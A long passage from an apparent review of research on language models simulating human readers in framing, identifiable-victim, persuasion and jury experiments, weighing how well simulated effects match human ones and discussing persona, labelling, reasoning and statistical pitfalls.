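In gain-loss experiments, the text around the problem can matter more than the wording of the options. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) introduces PsyAgentBench, a benchmark for investigating whether models that reproduce classic effects are responding to the situation or acting out an experiment described in their training data. Bose ran every combination of three variations in the prompt. The prompt either names the experiment or presents it as a routine task. It uses either the textbook scenario or an invented one with the same structure, which for the disease problem is a logistics failure. It gives the model no persona, a one-sentence description of someone agreeable, or a one-sentence description of someone "skeptical, independent-minded, and comfortable disagreeing with others".

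Bose tested framing on gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The table shows the percentage of choices for the sure option under gain wording minus the percentage under loss wording. This gap was 50 percentage points in Tversky and Kahneman's original experiment.

| Scenario | Experiment named | No persona | Agreeable | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | No | 2.0 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Disease | Yes | 61.9 | 56.2 | −31.9 |
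| Invented | No | 1.9 | 3.7 | −14.4 |
| Invented | Yes | 78.7 | 53.7 | −45.6 |

When the prompt gave no persona and did not name the experiment, the model took the sure option almost every time under both wordings. When the prompt named the experiment, the model took the sure option in 99.4% of disease trials with gain wording but in only 37.5% with loss wording. It seems to have treated the name as a request to produce the framing effect. People can react to such information in the opposite way, as in the donation experiment by Small and colleagues, where a short lesson about the identifiable victim effect almost removed it.

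The gap was smaller in the disease problem than in the invented one, but it should have been larger if gpt-oss-120B had simply been reproducing the 1981 percentages from memory. Another result in PsyAgentBench, however, looks like memory. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, several people give the same wrong answer about the length of a line before the participant answers. When the prompt named the experiment and assigned an agreeable persona, Llama 3.3 70B agreed with the majority in 46.2% of trials that used the textbook lines and 3.8% of trials that used strings of symbols instead.

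Bose suggests that the model may have learned that framing experiments generally produce a gap, or that it may behave differently because it recognises a test. These explanations could be separated by giving the model the disease problem with the wrong label, for example by telling it that it is in a study of anchoring, but Bose has not yet run that test.

The sceptical persona reversed the gap when the prompt named the experiment. The phrase "comfortable disagreeing with others" may have worked as an instruction to defy the expected result, which is easier to identify once the experiment is named. Bose similarly treats the wording of the personas as instructions rather than tests of personality. There is little reason to think sceptical people would prefer the gamble when they read about lives saved and the sure option when they read about deaths.

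A single independent researcher obtained these findings using one model at one temperature, with one scenario of each kind. Each cell of the table is based on about 160 responses per wording, so most of the underlying percentages have a margin of error of roughly 6 to 8 points. The jump from 2 to 62 points is therefore reliable for these prompts, but the further increase from 62 to 79 might be a quirk of the logistics story.

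Bose also describes two experiments that failed when run on models instead of people. In one, respondents state a preference and estimate how many others share it. People tend to overestimate, but the model underestimated by 3.8 to 18.5 points. The "others" were repeated samples of the same model, which agreed with one another far more than people do, a problem Bose calls population collapse.

The same problem can distort a framing result expressed as an effect size. Suppose willingness to have the operation shifts by 2 points. Cohen's d is 0.08 if real patients' ratings have a standard deviation of 25, but 1.0 if simulated patients are so alike that their standard deviation is 2. Bang and colleagues avoided this by dividing their simulated effects by the standard deviation of the human control group.

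In the other failed experiment, someone asked the model for something costly, in some cases after doing it a favour. The agreeable persona always agreed and the sceptical one almost never did, with or without the favour. A simulated patient described as terrified of surgery might likewise refuse it after reading either version of an answer, and the evaluator would learn nothing about the effect of the wording.

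### Large shifts without a label

Other models show large framing effects without being told about the experiment. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) tested six models on four scenarios: a disease outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. In each, a sure option saved a third of what was at risk, while a gamble saved either all of it or nothing. The study presented every scenario in both gain and loss wording and gave the models no personas.

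All six models chose the sure option less often under loss wording than under gain wording, with gaps ranging from 27 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79 for Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-4.1 chose it every time under gain wording and 38% of the time under loss wording, a gap of 62 points. In the 1981 study, more than a quarter of people gambled even under gain wording, which described lives saved. A model's gap can therefore be close to the human one even if its choices under each wording are not split the way people's were.

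Chandramouli and Gernand also let the models read up to two, three or four of seven cards before deciding. The cards gave details such as cost, timing and the worst case. With two cards, the framing gap was smaller in every model. With four, it was 4 points for GPT-4.1 but 66 for GPT-4o-mini, compared with 60 for GPT-4o-mini with no cards. The decline in most models is hard to interpret because most of the details counted against the gamble, so they could have pushed models towards the sure option without making them less sensitive to the wording. The prompt format also changed when cards were available.

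Even so, the cards are a useful warning for anyone testing an assistant. A real answer about surgery includes other information besides the survival figure, so a simulated reader's response to the one sentence may not predict its response to the whole answer well.

The human comparison is much weaker than the test on models. Chandramouli and Gernand gave the scenarios to 198 students, who could open up to four cards. When they had opened at most one card, students chose the sure option 69% of the time in the gain scenarios and 49% in the loss scenarios, a gap of about 19 points (95% confidence interval 8 to 30). But the students always saw the outbreak and fund scenarios first, framed as gains, and then the storm and wildfire scenarios, framed as losses, so the gap could partly reflect the topics or the order.

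Decisions made after opening more cards showed no clear gap, but students chose how many to open and the estimates were imprecise, so this doesn't show that reading more protects people from framing. All six models had larger gaps than the students, but that isn't enough to show that the models exaggerate the effect, because the designs aren't comparable and Gemini's 27-point gap is within the students' interval.

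### Why the studies point in different directions

Bose found almost no framing effect on gain-loss problems that the prompt does not label, while Chandramouli and Gernand found very large ones. One likely reason is that some models work through a problem step by step before they answer and others do not. Chandramouli and Gernand cite a 2026 comparison of 20 models by Ge and colleagues, in which conversational models were sensitive to gain-loss wording and reasoning models were not. The six models in the information-access study all answered directly, with Gemini's reasoning switched off, whereas Bose's gpt-oss-120B is a reasoning model. Qwen, which overreacted in the political experiment, also had its reasoning switched off.

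A model that works through the disease problem can calculate that a one-in-three chance of saving 600 people has the same expected outcome as saving 200 for certain. It can then make the same choice under either wording. People could do this calculation too, but many in laboratory studies evidently don't base their choice on it. Simulating readers with a reasoning model therefore risks missing shifts that real people would show, and using a model that answers directly risks finding shifts that they wouldn't. This explanation fits the results, but the studies differ in many other ways. A better test would switch reasoning on and off in one model, keep the same personas and texts, and compare both sets of answers with those of real people.

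The results also depend on exact wording. Chandramouli and Gernand wrote two paraphrases of each original scenario, with the same numbers and the same gain or loss wording. Without cards, the gap differed between versions by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, most of the gap that remained with cards came from the outbreak scenario described in terms of deaths. Leaving out the outbreak scenario reduced their gaps to between 0 and 3 points. Either model could therefore look strongly biased or almost unbiased, depending on which scenario a researcher used.

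PsyAgentBench shows that the label and the persona add further differences, and the kind of framing probably matters too. In the political experiment, the framed groups read a text that the control group did not. A model may treat that text as a hint about what the answer should be, or as new information about the issue. In the disease problem, both groups read about the same programmes and have to choose one. The same model could therefore overreact to a news text but not respond to gain-loss wording.

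### The model's own bias and the bias it portrays

The six models in the information-access study had no personas, so the shifts in their answers are evidence of the models' own bias, meaning the way a model's answers change with presentation when it isn't portraying anyone. Simulated bias is the change that comes from portraying a person whom the presentation would sway. The two are easy to confuse because a model's own bias can still affect the answers it gives as that person.

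*LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly* provides clear evidence of a model's own bias when it acts as a shopping assistant. The paper introduces FramingBench, which tests seven models on products from ten consumer areas. The researchers rewrote comparison articles using 19 influence techniques from research on communication and advertising, but kept the product specifications the same. The rewrites changed every model's rankings, and one technique put a chosen product first in 76% of cases.

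A company could mistake this for a finding about its customers. If simulated shoppers prefer a product after reading a rewritten article, that preference may reflect how shoppers respond, or how the model would rank products for anyone. FramingBench shows that a model's choices can shift substantially even when it isn't simulating a person, but it doesn't show which influence techniques work on people. Asking users to state their criteria for choosing reduced the problem more than standard defences against malicious text did. This may be related to what Bang and colleagues found, since their latent-predisposition personas also gave the model information beyond the text it was reading.

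Models show the same kind of bias when they give medical and financial advice. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) tested seven models on high-stakes questions that stated the same probability as either a gain or a loss. According to Chandramouli and Gernand's summary, the wording changed the category of recommendation in about a third of matched sets of prompts. Most of these changes were to or from an uncertain answer, and direct reversals were less common. Putting the probabilities into a standard form reduced category changes to 6.7% in a robustness test. This can make an assistant more consistent, but it would be a mistake in a simulated reader, because real readers see the assistant's original wording.

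An evaluator can estimate how much a persona contributes by also running each pair of texts without it. Suppose the mortality version lowers willingness to have the operation by 10 points, both when the model has no persona and when it plays an anxious 70-year-old. The persona then makes no difference to the shift. Even if real 70-year-olds also shift by 10 points, this agreement is no reason to trust the model's portrayal of a calm 30-year-old.

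In *CoBRA*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2025) gave four models the disease problem with no persona, with the persona of a pharmacy shopkeeper, or with the same persona but the job changed to professor of economics. Earlier research on people suggested that economists might be less prone to framing. Only GPT-4o Mini fit this pattern. With DeepSeek-v3, the economist was more affected than the shopkeeper, and with Mistral 7B, all three versions behaved much alike.

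In the sample prompt that Liu and colleagues print, the model has to choose between a programme that saves 200 of 600 people and one that results in 400 deaths. These outcomes are the same, so the prompt measures a preference between two descriptions seen side by side. People shown both would probably notice the equivalence. The pilot is good evidence that a job title affects different models differently, but weaker evidence about how much a framed answer would shift a reader who saw only one version.

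### Setting susceptibility with a dial

Liu and colleagues set the strength of an agent's bias directly, using a system called CoBRA that they presented in a paper for CHI 2026, a conference on human-computer interaction. A researcher can ask for an agent with a framing effect of, say, 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4. CoBRA runs the agent through classic experiments, calculates its bias score and compares it with the target. If the two differ, it changes the prompt, the model's internal activations or its weights, and tests again until they match. It covers four biases, including framing, with eight experiments.

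Liu and colleagues report that agents adjusted in this way behave consistently across models and sampling temperatures, and with or without reasoning. That would remove much of the variation that makes ordinary personas unreliable. Such agents would also be useful for training an assistant with simulated users of known and varied susceptibility.

It is harder to establish whether a setting made on one task holds on another. CoBRA provides some evidence that it can, though the tendency tested was following the crowd, not susceptibility to framing. The researchers adjusted how readily agents follow the crowd, then had them read negative social media posts in a simulation. Agents with a higher setting showed larger shifts in sentiment. The setting therefore changed behaviour in the expected direction on a different task, but this doesn't show that people with the same tendency would shift by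 the same amount.

There are good reasons to expect corrections for framing bias to transfer poorly between scenarios. GPT-4o's remaining gap with cards came mostly from the disease problem, so reducing its bias there could leave the other scenarios almost unchanged or push them too far. In PsyAgentBench, a single sentence about being sceptical eliminated conformity, reversed the framing effect and only slightly reduced anchoring. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, found similarly uneven results when they tried to reduce bias in three models. Instructions to ignore the order of options greatly reduced reliance on order, but comparable instructions made judgements under uncertainty slightly worse. When they adjusted internal activations instead, different kinds of bias needed adjustments of different strengths at different layers.

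People's susceptibility to framing varies between tasks, so a simulated reader's susceptibility setting should probably vary too. To choose that setting, the evaluator needs to know how strongly people respond to the text under test, which is what the simulation was supposed to reveal. Adjusting the setting can show what would follow if readers had a given susceptibility, but not how susceptible people actually are.

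### Simulating experiments that nobody has run

Some simulations with personas match human averages closely. In *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans*, Moon, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied games in which Democrats and Republicans share money. They used base models, which have learned to continue text but have not yet been trained as assistants. They argue that assistant training replaces a wide range of human voices with a single helpful one. The researchers gave each simulated player a long life story, which they produced by interviewing a base model.

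In the dictator game, one player decides how much money to give another. A 2014 study found that people gave members of their own party 0.67 more on average than members of the other party, in the game's currency. In a 2019 study the difference was 2.40. Moon and colleagues' simulation, using Mistral-Small, gave 0.72 and 2.38. They told the model which year it was and filtered out inconsistent responses. Without those steps, the differences were 0.33 and 1.14. The human results were available when the researchers compared these methods, so the close match may partly reflect the choice of method.

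The 2019 researchers had suggested that partisanship had grown over time. But their instructions also differed from those of 2014, and ended with a reminder in bold of the other player's party. Moon and colleagues simulated every combination of year, instructions and participant pool. On average, changing the instructions increased the partisan difference by 1.18, changing the year increased it by 0.40, and changing the pool had almost no effect. In the trust game, where the money triples on its way to the other player, the effect was 0.41 for the instructions and 0.16 for the year.

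"Framing" here means the wording of the game's instructions, not a choice described as a gain or a loss. The experiment still tests presentation, and it could be valuable because it may explain why two human studies disagreed. But people took part in only two of the eight combinations in the dictator game. A simulator could match both results while overstating the effect of the instructions and understating the effect of the year. The exaggerated effects in Bang and colleagues' experiment make this a serious possibility, though their models had different training and personas. Running the 2014 and 2019 instructions side by side on people today would test the claim about wording directly.

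Simulated readers can also help researchers find flaws in a study's design before it begins, even if their conclusions shift by more or less than real people's would. The system in *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026) gives a draft questionnaire to 50 personas and examines the reasoning each produces before answering, to see whether they interpret a question in different ways. The simulated reasoning produced more new and higher-quality criticisms of the designs than small human pilots did. Twelve researchers who tried the system on their own studies found it useful.

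In the disease problem, such a check might show the evaluator, before recruiting anyone, that "200 people will be saved" can mean at least 200. The alternative reading only has to be plausible, which the evaluator can judge by rereading the sentence.

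## Stories, victims and emotional appeals shown to simulated readers

Models playing donors have sometimes reacted more strongly to a described victim than people do, but models playing members of an online forum seem to resist purely emotional arguments that changed some real members' minds. An evaluator who has simulated patients read a story about a retired teacher's recovery could therefore find an effect that real patients wouldn't show, or miss one that they would, depending on the model and the question. In most of these studies the story or appeal also adds facts, so a model that responds to it may be responding only to those facts and not to the vividness.

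### Five dollars for one child or for millions

In *Narrative over Numbers*, Raiyan (2026) adapted the Save the Children experiment by Small and colleagues for 16 models from nine organisations. The paper's ten experiments produced 51,955 valid answers. In the basic version, the prompt told the model that it had just earned $5 for completing a survey and could donate any whole number of dollars. The model then read about either Rokia, a hungry seven-year-old girl in Mali, or food shortages affecting millions of people in four African countries. After choosing an amount, it rated reactions such as how upset or sympathetic it felt.

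Raiyan describes the models as independent evaluators for a philanthropic organisation, but the printed prompts mostly give them a different role. In nine of the ten experiments, the model played a participant in a behavioural economics study and had to answer "as a person would". The basic experiment used a mix of this role, a donation adviser role and no role. Most of the answers therefore come from simulated donors, but the prompt gave these donors no age, income or views about charity, so the results show how a model answers when asked to play an unspecified person.

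On average, the models in the basic experiment gave $4.06 after reading about Rokia and $3.79 after reading the statistics, a pooled d of 0.223. Raiyan points out that this is about twice the human meta-analytic estimate of 0.10, and cites the replication that found no effect in people. The gap is only 27 cents, however, compared with $1.66 in the original experiment. After reading the statistics, the models gave more than three times as much as real participants had, which left little room below the $5 maximum for larger donations to Rokia. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the smaller Llama 3 assistant gave the full $5 every time, so tests using them would not detect a shift towards greater generosity in people.

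The 0.223 is also uncertain. An appendix splits the basic experiment by temperature and reports a d of 0.243 at a temperature of 0 and 0.096 at 0.7. At both temperatures, the average donations are lower than the $4.06 and $3.79 reported for the whole experiment, which is impossible if all the figures describe the same answers. Combining the appendix's two groups gives a d of about 0.13, only slightly above the human estimate. So whether models double the human effect depends on which of Raiyan's figures one uses.

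Individual models differed far more than this. Kimi K2.5 had a d of 1.56 and GPT-OSS-120B one of 1.55, while GPT-5.2 favoured the statistical victims, with a d of −0.85. Some of these results were unstable across temperatures. GPT-OSS-120B's d went from −0.39 at a temperature of 0 to 2.64 at 0.7, and GPT-5.2's went from 0.44 to −1.57. Each model responded repeatedly to only a handful of versions of each text, so the large number of trials is weak evidence of how it would respond to a new story. An evaluator who picked one of these models could falsely find a large shift, find no shift, or find one in the wrong direction.

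Besides being more vivid than the statistics, Rokia's description states that the gift will change her life and lists food, education and medical care. The statistical appeal doesn't describe what a donation would achieve, so a donor could reasonably prefer the appeal that explains where the money goes. The result also depends heavily on the choice of texts. In another of the ten experiments, which compared longer descriptions of sick children with regional statistics, the pooled d was between 0.99 and 1.26, depending on where the victims lived.

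### Where the pattern departs from people

Simulated and human donors can show the same average effect by accident, so it helps to check whether they also respond alike to changes in the experiment. In the experiment by Small and colleagues, a lesson reduced people's donations to the girl. When Raiyan gave models a similar lesson, their donations to the identified child stayed the same, but their donations after the statistics fell by 18 cents, widening the gap from 36 to 54 cents. The lesson therefore reduced a different kind of donation in the models than in people, though Raiyan calls this a close replication of the human result.

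The models also differed from people in how they responded to groups. In earlier experiments, Kogut and Ritov found that identifying victims made people more willing to give to a single victim but not to a group of eight. Among the models, identification had a slightly larger effect for groups (d = 0.38) than for single victims (d = 0.25). With full descriptions, the models gave almost exactly the same amount, about $3.60, to a single child and to a group of eight.

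The model's emotion ratings seem to show a more human pattern, but they are weak evidence that anything like distress produced its donations. In the experiment on groups, distress ratings statistically accounted for 27% of the effect of identification on donations, and empathy ratings for 6%. Kogut and Ritov had also linked people's donations more to distress than to empathy. However, the answer format required the model to state its donation before rating its feelings, so it may have chosen the ratings to fit the donation.

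### Instructions to reason

Raiyan tested whether having the model think before answering would reduce the effect, as deliberation is supposed to do in people. One group of prompts had no instruction to think first. The others included an instruction to think step by step about the situation and the donation's impact, about the victims' feelings, or about cost-effectiveness.

| Instruction | Given to identified child | Given after statistics | d |
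|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.00 | $2.83 | 0.15 |
| Standard step-by-step reasoning | $3.26 | $2.84 | 0.41 |
| Reasoning about victims' feelings | $3.51 | $3.22 | 0.28 |
| Utilitarian reasoning | $3.15 | $3.23 | −0.05 |

The standard instruction nearly tripled the effect, even though it asked the model to consider how many people could be helped and the most effective use of the money. Utilitarian reasoning, which covered lives saved per dollar and total welfare, eliminated the effect, mainly by raising donations after the statistics by 40 cents. Donations to the child also rose slightly. Raiyan suggests that ordinary step-by-step reasoning lets the model add emotional justifications that each reinforce the last, but has not checked this against the reasoning the models wrote.

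This complicates the idea that reasoning protects a model from framing. Unlike the two descriptions in the disease problem, Rokia's appeal and the famine statistics are not equivalent. No calculation shows that they deserve the same donation, so reasoning can lead a model to favor either one or neither. GPT-OSS-120B, which barely reacted to gain-loss wording in Bose's tests unless the prompt named the experiment, had one of the largest victim effects here. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, gave more after the statistics. Turning on reasoning to remove false alarms about gain-loss wording could therefore create false alarms about victim stories.

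The utilitarian instruction may be useful for a model that advises a charity, but a simulated donor should reason that way only if real donors do. Other instructions can change simulated generosity just as easily. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), a model dividing money with another player gave away 49.1% with a generous persona and 22.1% with a selfish one. People in earlier research gave about 28%. A researcher could adjust the persona to match the human average without learning how the simulated donor would react to a story.

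Instructions can change the difference in giving between two texts as well as the overall amount given. *FairFund-Bench* (2026) asked models to divide aid among requests that attributed hardship either to circumstances or to the applicant's own conduct. The median gap between the two kinds of request was $165 under the basic prompt, $280 when the prompt named need as the criterion, and $381 when it named merit. The ranking of the models changed less than the dollar amounts, so a comparison between models may still hold when a change of prompt makes the size of the effect meaningless.

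### Replies that changed someone's mind

Donations measure generosity, but an evaluator of AI answers usually wants to know what readers believe. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used an archive of the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, where people post an opinion for others to challenge and award a "delta" to replies that persuade them. The researchers assembled 3,016 pairs of replies, each pair responding to the same post, with one reply that earned a delta and one that did not. Eight models played the original poster, read one reply at a time and judged whether it had changed their view.

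Half the replies had succeeded, so random guesses would have been wrong 50% of the time. The models were wrong 41.1% to 46.1% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. The models also erred in different directions. GLM-4.7 rejected about 62% of the replies that had succeeded, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 75% of the replies that had failed.

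These scores don't rule out using models to estimate average shifts. Each model had to match a particular stranger's reaction using only what was in the post. Other people might have done poorly at this too, but the test didn't include them for comparison. Errors tied to a style of writing would be more serious, because they would affect every simulated reader of one version and so wouldn't cancel out when the results are averaged.

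Chen and colleagues found differences of this kind. Replies that relied only on emotion persuaded 41.67% of posters but an average of 24.34% of simulated posters. The gap is large, but these replies made up just 1.0% of the sample, or about 60 replies, so the human figure alone has a margin of error of about 12 points. Replies that combined emotion with argument and an appeal to credibility, such as personal experience or expertise, made up 15.2% of the sample and persuaded the models more often than people, at 65.93% compared with 57.08%. The models therefore don't seem to discount emotion in every case.

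The comparison suggests that models give too much weight to credibility, though this too depends on which appeals it is combined with. Credibility alone persuaded people and models at almost the same rate, about 30%, but only around a dozen replies used it alone. Replies more often persuaded posters when they used definite words such as "certainly" and introduced words that were not in the original post. Definite words made no detectable difference to the models, which favoured replies that stayed closer to the post's vocabulary.

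If these differences hold for AI answers, simulated readers could fail to show a shift that a confident tone or a purely emotional passage would cause in people. They could also change their conclusions when an answer adds a doctor's credentials to an otherwise identical argument, even though people would not. But the data are correlations from replies that differed in many ways, so a controlled test would have to change one feature at a time.

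When Chen and colleagues asked the models to predict the poster's reaction as outside observers, all eight predicted persuasion less often than when they played the poster. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rejected about 76% of the replies that had persuaded the actual poster, compared with 16% when it played the poster. Chen and colleagues suggest that playing the poster puts a model under more pressure to agree with the argument, which would resemble the tendency of assistants to agree with their users. People tend to make the opposite error and expect persuasive messages to affect others more than themselves. An evaluator who asks a model to predict readers' reactions instead of playing a reader may therefore avoid some false alarms but miss many real effects.

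### Too much reaction and too little

A model can overreact to a victim and underreact to an emotional argument because the two tasks are very different. The simulated donor has no real money to lose, and generosity fits the helpful manner that assistant training encourages. In Raiyan's comparison, the larger Llama 3 assistant had a d of 1.38, compared with 0.47 for the base model, though training may not be the only difference between the two. The simulated poster, by contrast, has an opinion to defend and must explain whether a reply changed it. A purely emotional reply gives the model little to cite as a reason for changing its opinion.

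The studies also measure different outcomes. A donor can give one dollar more without changing any belief about hunger, while a poster has to change their mind enough to say that the original claim no longer holds. A small shift would show up in average donations but not in a yes-or-no judgement. DeepSeek-V3 is the only model the studies share, so some of the contrast may come from the choice of models.

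The same simulated patient could therefore overreact to the retired teacher's story when asked whether to have the operation and ignore it when asked whether surgery is safe. People's reactions may also depend on the question, but nothing here shows that simulated patients' reactions would vary in the same way, so the evaluator has to test each question separately.

### Simulated jurors

Emotional appeals can also backfire. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, had 20 models play jurors in 500 invented criminal cases. The jurors' personas ranged from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. Each juror decided the case with and without a statement of about 15 sentences from the defendant, who might plead self-defence, express remorse or appeal for sympathy. Wu scored verdicts from 0 for not guilty to 15 for the most serious crime.

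Between 68% and 86% of verdicts stayed the same, depending on the model. In 15 of the 20 models, the statement made verdicts harsher on average, by up to 0.59 points. Gemini 3 Flash had the largest shift toward leniency, at 0.55 points. Some simulated jurors treated remorse as an admission of guilt, or found that an emotional speech contradicted the evidence.

Wu also had twelve Americans without legal training give verdicts in 25 of the cases, read the statements and decide again. Their verdicts became 0.29 points harsher on average, and 70% did not change. On the same cases, the models' average changes ranged from 0.50 points more lenient to 0.92 points harsher. Sixteen of the 20 models also became harsher on average, and the average changes for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 were within about 0.01 points of the human one. With so few people, a match that close is partly luck.

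The human participants knew their earlier verdict when they read the statement, and may have kept it to be consistent. The simulated jurors were told to consider the speech "especially" and were told that their background might affect their decision, which could have increased both effects. The statements also add claims about what happened. In one printed case, the defendant says her partner had come at her with a bottle. That matters to a plea of self-defence however plainly she puts it, so a change of verdict could be a sound response.

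The most consistent influence on the simulated jurors was how well the defendant's background fitted their own politics. Wu could not test this in people, partly because nearly all the participants described themselves as close to neutral. Wu adds that people easily overlook a defendant's background in a written survey, whereas models treat it as though the defendant were a real person. This difference would be a fault in a simulation used to evaluate written answers. If an assistant mentions that a patient is a retired teacher and human readers pay no attention, a simulated reader that identifies with her will falsely indicate that the detail influences people.

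### Looking for triggers in the text

A model can also search an answer for passages that might bias a reader, without playing the reader. In *BAIT*, Fettach and De Bie (2026) tested how well six models do this on 50 news articles. Two trained annotators marked nine kinds of bias trigger, including authority bias, negativity bias and the identifiable victim effect, and a third person settled the final labels. The models had to list the triggers in each article and quote the passages responsible.

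The models were much better at listing which triggers an article contained than at locating them in the text. Both tasks were scored with F1, which is high only when a model finds most of the marked items and adds few others; a perfect score is 1. With ten annotated examples in the prompt, the models scored 0.64 to 0.69 on listing triggers, compared with 0.745 when the researchers scored one annotator against the other. On locating them, the best model scored 0.22 and the annotators 0.50. The average for locating identifiable-victim triggers was 0.09, though just seven articles contained any.

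Many of the errors were false alarms triggered by wording. On average, the models flagged authority bias in 30 articles, but the final labels included it in only 19. The annotators counted an expert quote only if the expert's standing replaced evidence, but the models often flagged any expert or institution. The models also flagged negativity bias in 39 articles, compared with 23 in the final labels, in one case because of a plainly reported death toll. A similar model checking the surgery answer might flag "10 of every 100 die" only because it mentions death.

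In a first screen, the misses are more serious than these false alarms, particularly if a developer wants to know which sentence to rewrite. The models may do better with fuller guidance, since they received a one-line definition of each trigger while the annotators had a detailed codebook. But even a perfect score would show only that a model agrees with the annotators. Fettach and De Bie did not measure whether the marked passages changed any reader's conclusion, so a passage that the model and the annotators both flag could still be a false alarm.

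### Changing vividness alone

None of these studies both varies vividness alone and compares matched human and simulated readers of the same material. Hwang and colleagues came closer with their vivid rewrites, but measured only models' decisions. None of the studies uses images, although the original appeal for the little girl included her picture.

One of Raiyan's experiments tested how adding details about a child in need affected simulated donations. The description gained an age, a gender, a name, a place and finally a life story. Adding the age raised donations by 38 cents, but the next three details lowered them to $3.27, and the full story then raised them to $3.62. Donations therefore did not rise steadily as the child became more concrete. The experiment does not isolate the effect of vividness, because age is also a sign of vulnerability and the full story added facts about the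 child's illness and weight.

A proper test of the surgery answer would give human and simulated patients either the retired teacher's story or its plain equivalent, then ask both groups the same questions about risk and willingness to have the operation. A simulated patient who ignores the vivid wording might be responding as real patients would, but showing this would take a human sample large enough to detect a small shift in answers.

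## Comparisons across large archives of human experiments

A single experiment can make a simulator look much better or worse than it is, so some researchers test models on archives of completed experiments. For each experiment, the model reads the text given to each group and answers the same question, usually many times and often with different personas. The researchers then compare the simulated treatment effect (the difference that an experimental condition makes to the average answer) with the effect in the original participants.

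A conclusion shift is a treatment effect between two conditions that contain the same facts. Many experiments in these archives change the facts too. A model could therefore do well on an archive by predicting how people respond to new information, even if it predicts their responses to wording poorly.

### Seventy survey experiments

In the 2024 working paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants. They prompted GPT-4 to answer as representative samples of Americans would. The simulated effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones and were at least as accurate as human forecasters' predictions.

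The version published in 2026, *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. It adds 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which test many treatments at once. Correlations between predicted and actual effects were lower for the megastudies, but comparable to those for pooled expert forecasts. In the main archive, the predictions systematically overestimated effect sizes.

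The overestimates cancelled most of the benefit of the high correlation. In *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) reanalysed 156 comparisons from this archive about which the original researchers had made hypotheses. GPT-4's predicted effects correlated with the human ones at 0.81, but their mean squared error was only 10% lower than predicting zero every time would give. Multiplying all the predictions by a single factor, estimated from the other experiments, increased this reduction to 66%.

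*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) notes that the 2024 correlations for GPT-4 were low for field experiments and for differences in effect between demographic groups. A model that predicts the average shift well may therefore still predict poorly which groups are more susceptible.

*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports more success with field experiments. Its system predicted the outcomes of 276 experiments from the economics literature with 78% accuracy, but was less accurate on topics such as ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. Predicting an outcome is easier than predicting the size of an effect, so this result doesn't contradict the earlier one.

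### Significant effects where people showed none

In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) tested models on 156 experiments from five leading psychology and management journals. According to the School of Economics and Management at Tsinghua, the researchers' university, the final version appeared in *Nature Computational Science* in August 2025. All the experiments used written scenarios. Each model answered as many times as the original study had participants, and saw only one condition at a time.

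The researchers counted an effect as replicated if it was significant in people and the model produced a significant effect in the same direction. GPT-4 replicated 72.7% of main effects, DeepSeek V3 76.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 80.6%. For interactions, where the effect of one condition depends on another, the rates ranged from 45.7% to 62.9%. An evaluator who asks whether the retired teacher's story has more influence when mortality figures accompany it is testing an interaction.

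Other archives give similar rates. The review *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) describes a test of 133 effects from 45 studies in media psychology and communication. More than 19,000 personas run on Claude 3.5 reproduced 76% of the main effects. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) covers nine experiments on operations management. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model reproduced seven of them, while the 7-billion-parameter version reproduced only three.

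The simulated effects in the journal archive were two to three times as large as the human ones. Some of this gap may arise because the researchers converted effects to correlation coefficients, which population collapse inflates as it does Cohen's d. A comparison in raw scale points might therefore show a smaller gap.

The finding most relevant to an invariance test is that the models produced significant effects in 68% to 83% of cases where the effect in people was not significant. Cui and colleagues suggest that, because models don't get tired or distracted, their responses might reveal real but subtle effects that noise hides in human data. They also recognise that the models' effects may be false positives.

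Whichever explanation is right, a significant simulated effect is weak evidence of a significant human one. The models produced a significant effect in the right direction for 73% to 81% of the effects that were significant in people, and a significant effect in either direction for a similar share of the effects that were not significant in people. An evaluator who knows only that simulated patients responded significantly differently to versions A and B therefore knows very little about whether real patients would.

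The researchers also adapted the prompts for 35.3% of the experiments. For example, if a model ignored an important framing element, they restructured the prompt to highlight it. This makes sense when replicating a known effect, and replication rates were comparable without the adaptations. But highlighting the framing would spoil a presentation-invariance evaluation, which tests whether readers react to framing when nobody points it out.

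### Why a high correlation is not enough

Suppose an evaluator compares people with simulated readers on four pairs of presentations. These invented effects are in standard deviations.

| Pair | Shift in people | Shift in simulated readers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.998, because the points lie very close to the line

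simulated shift = 0.13 + 3.8 × human shift

The simulator therefore adds a constant to every effect as well as nearly quadrupling the human part, and correlation ignores both errors.

The first pair has no effect on human readers, but it shifts the simulated readers by 0.15. With 1,000 simulated readers per version, the standard error is about 0.045, so this shift is more than three standard errors from zero. A developer would conclude with great confidence that the presentation biases readers. Dividing all the simulated shifts by 3.8 would still leave the first at 0.04 instead of zero. To remove the constant as well, the evaluator needs human results for a statistical correction.

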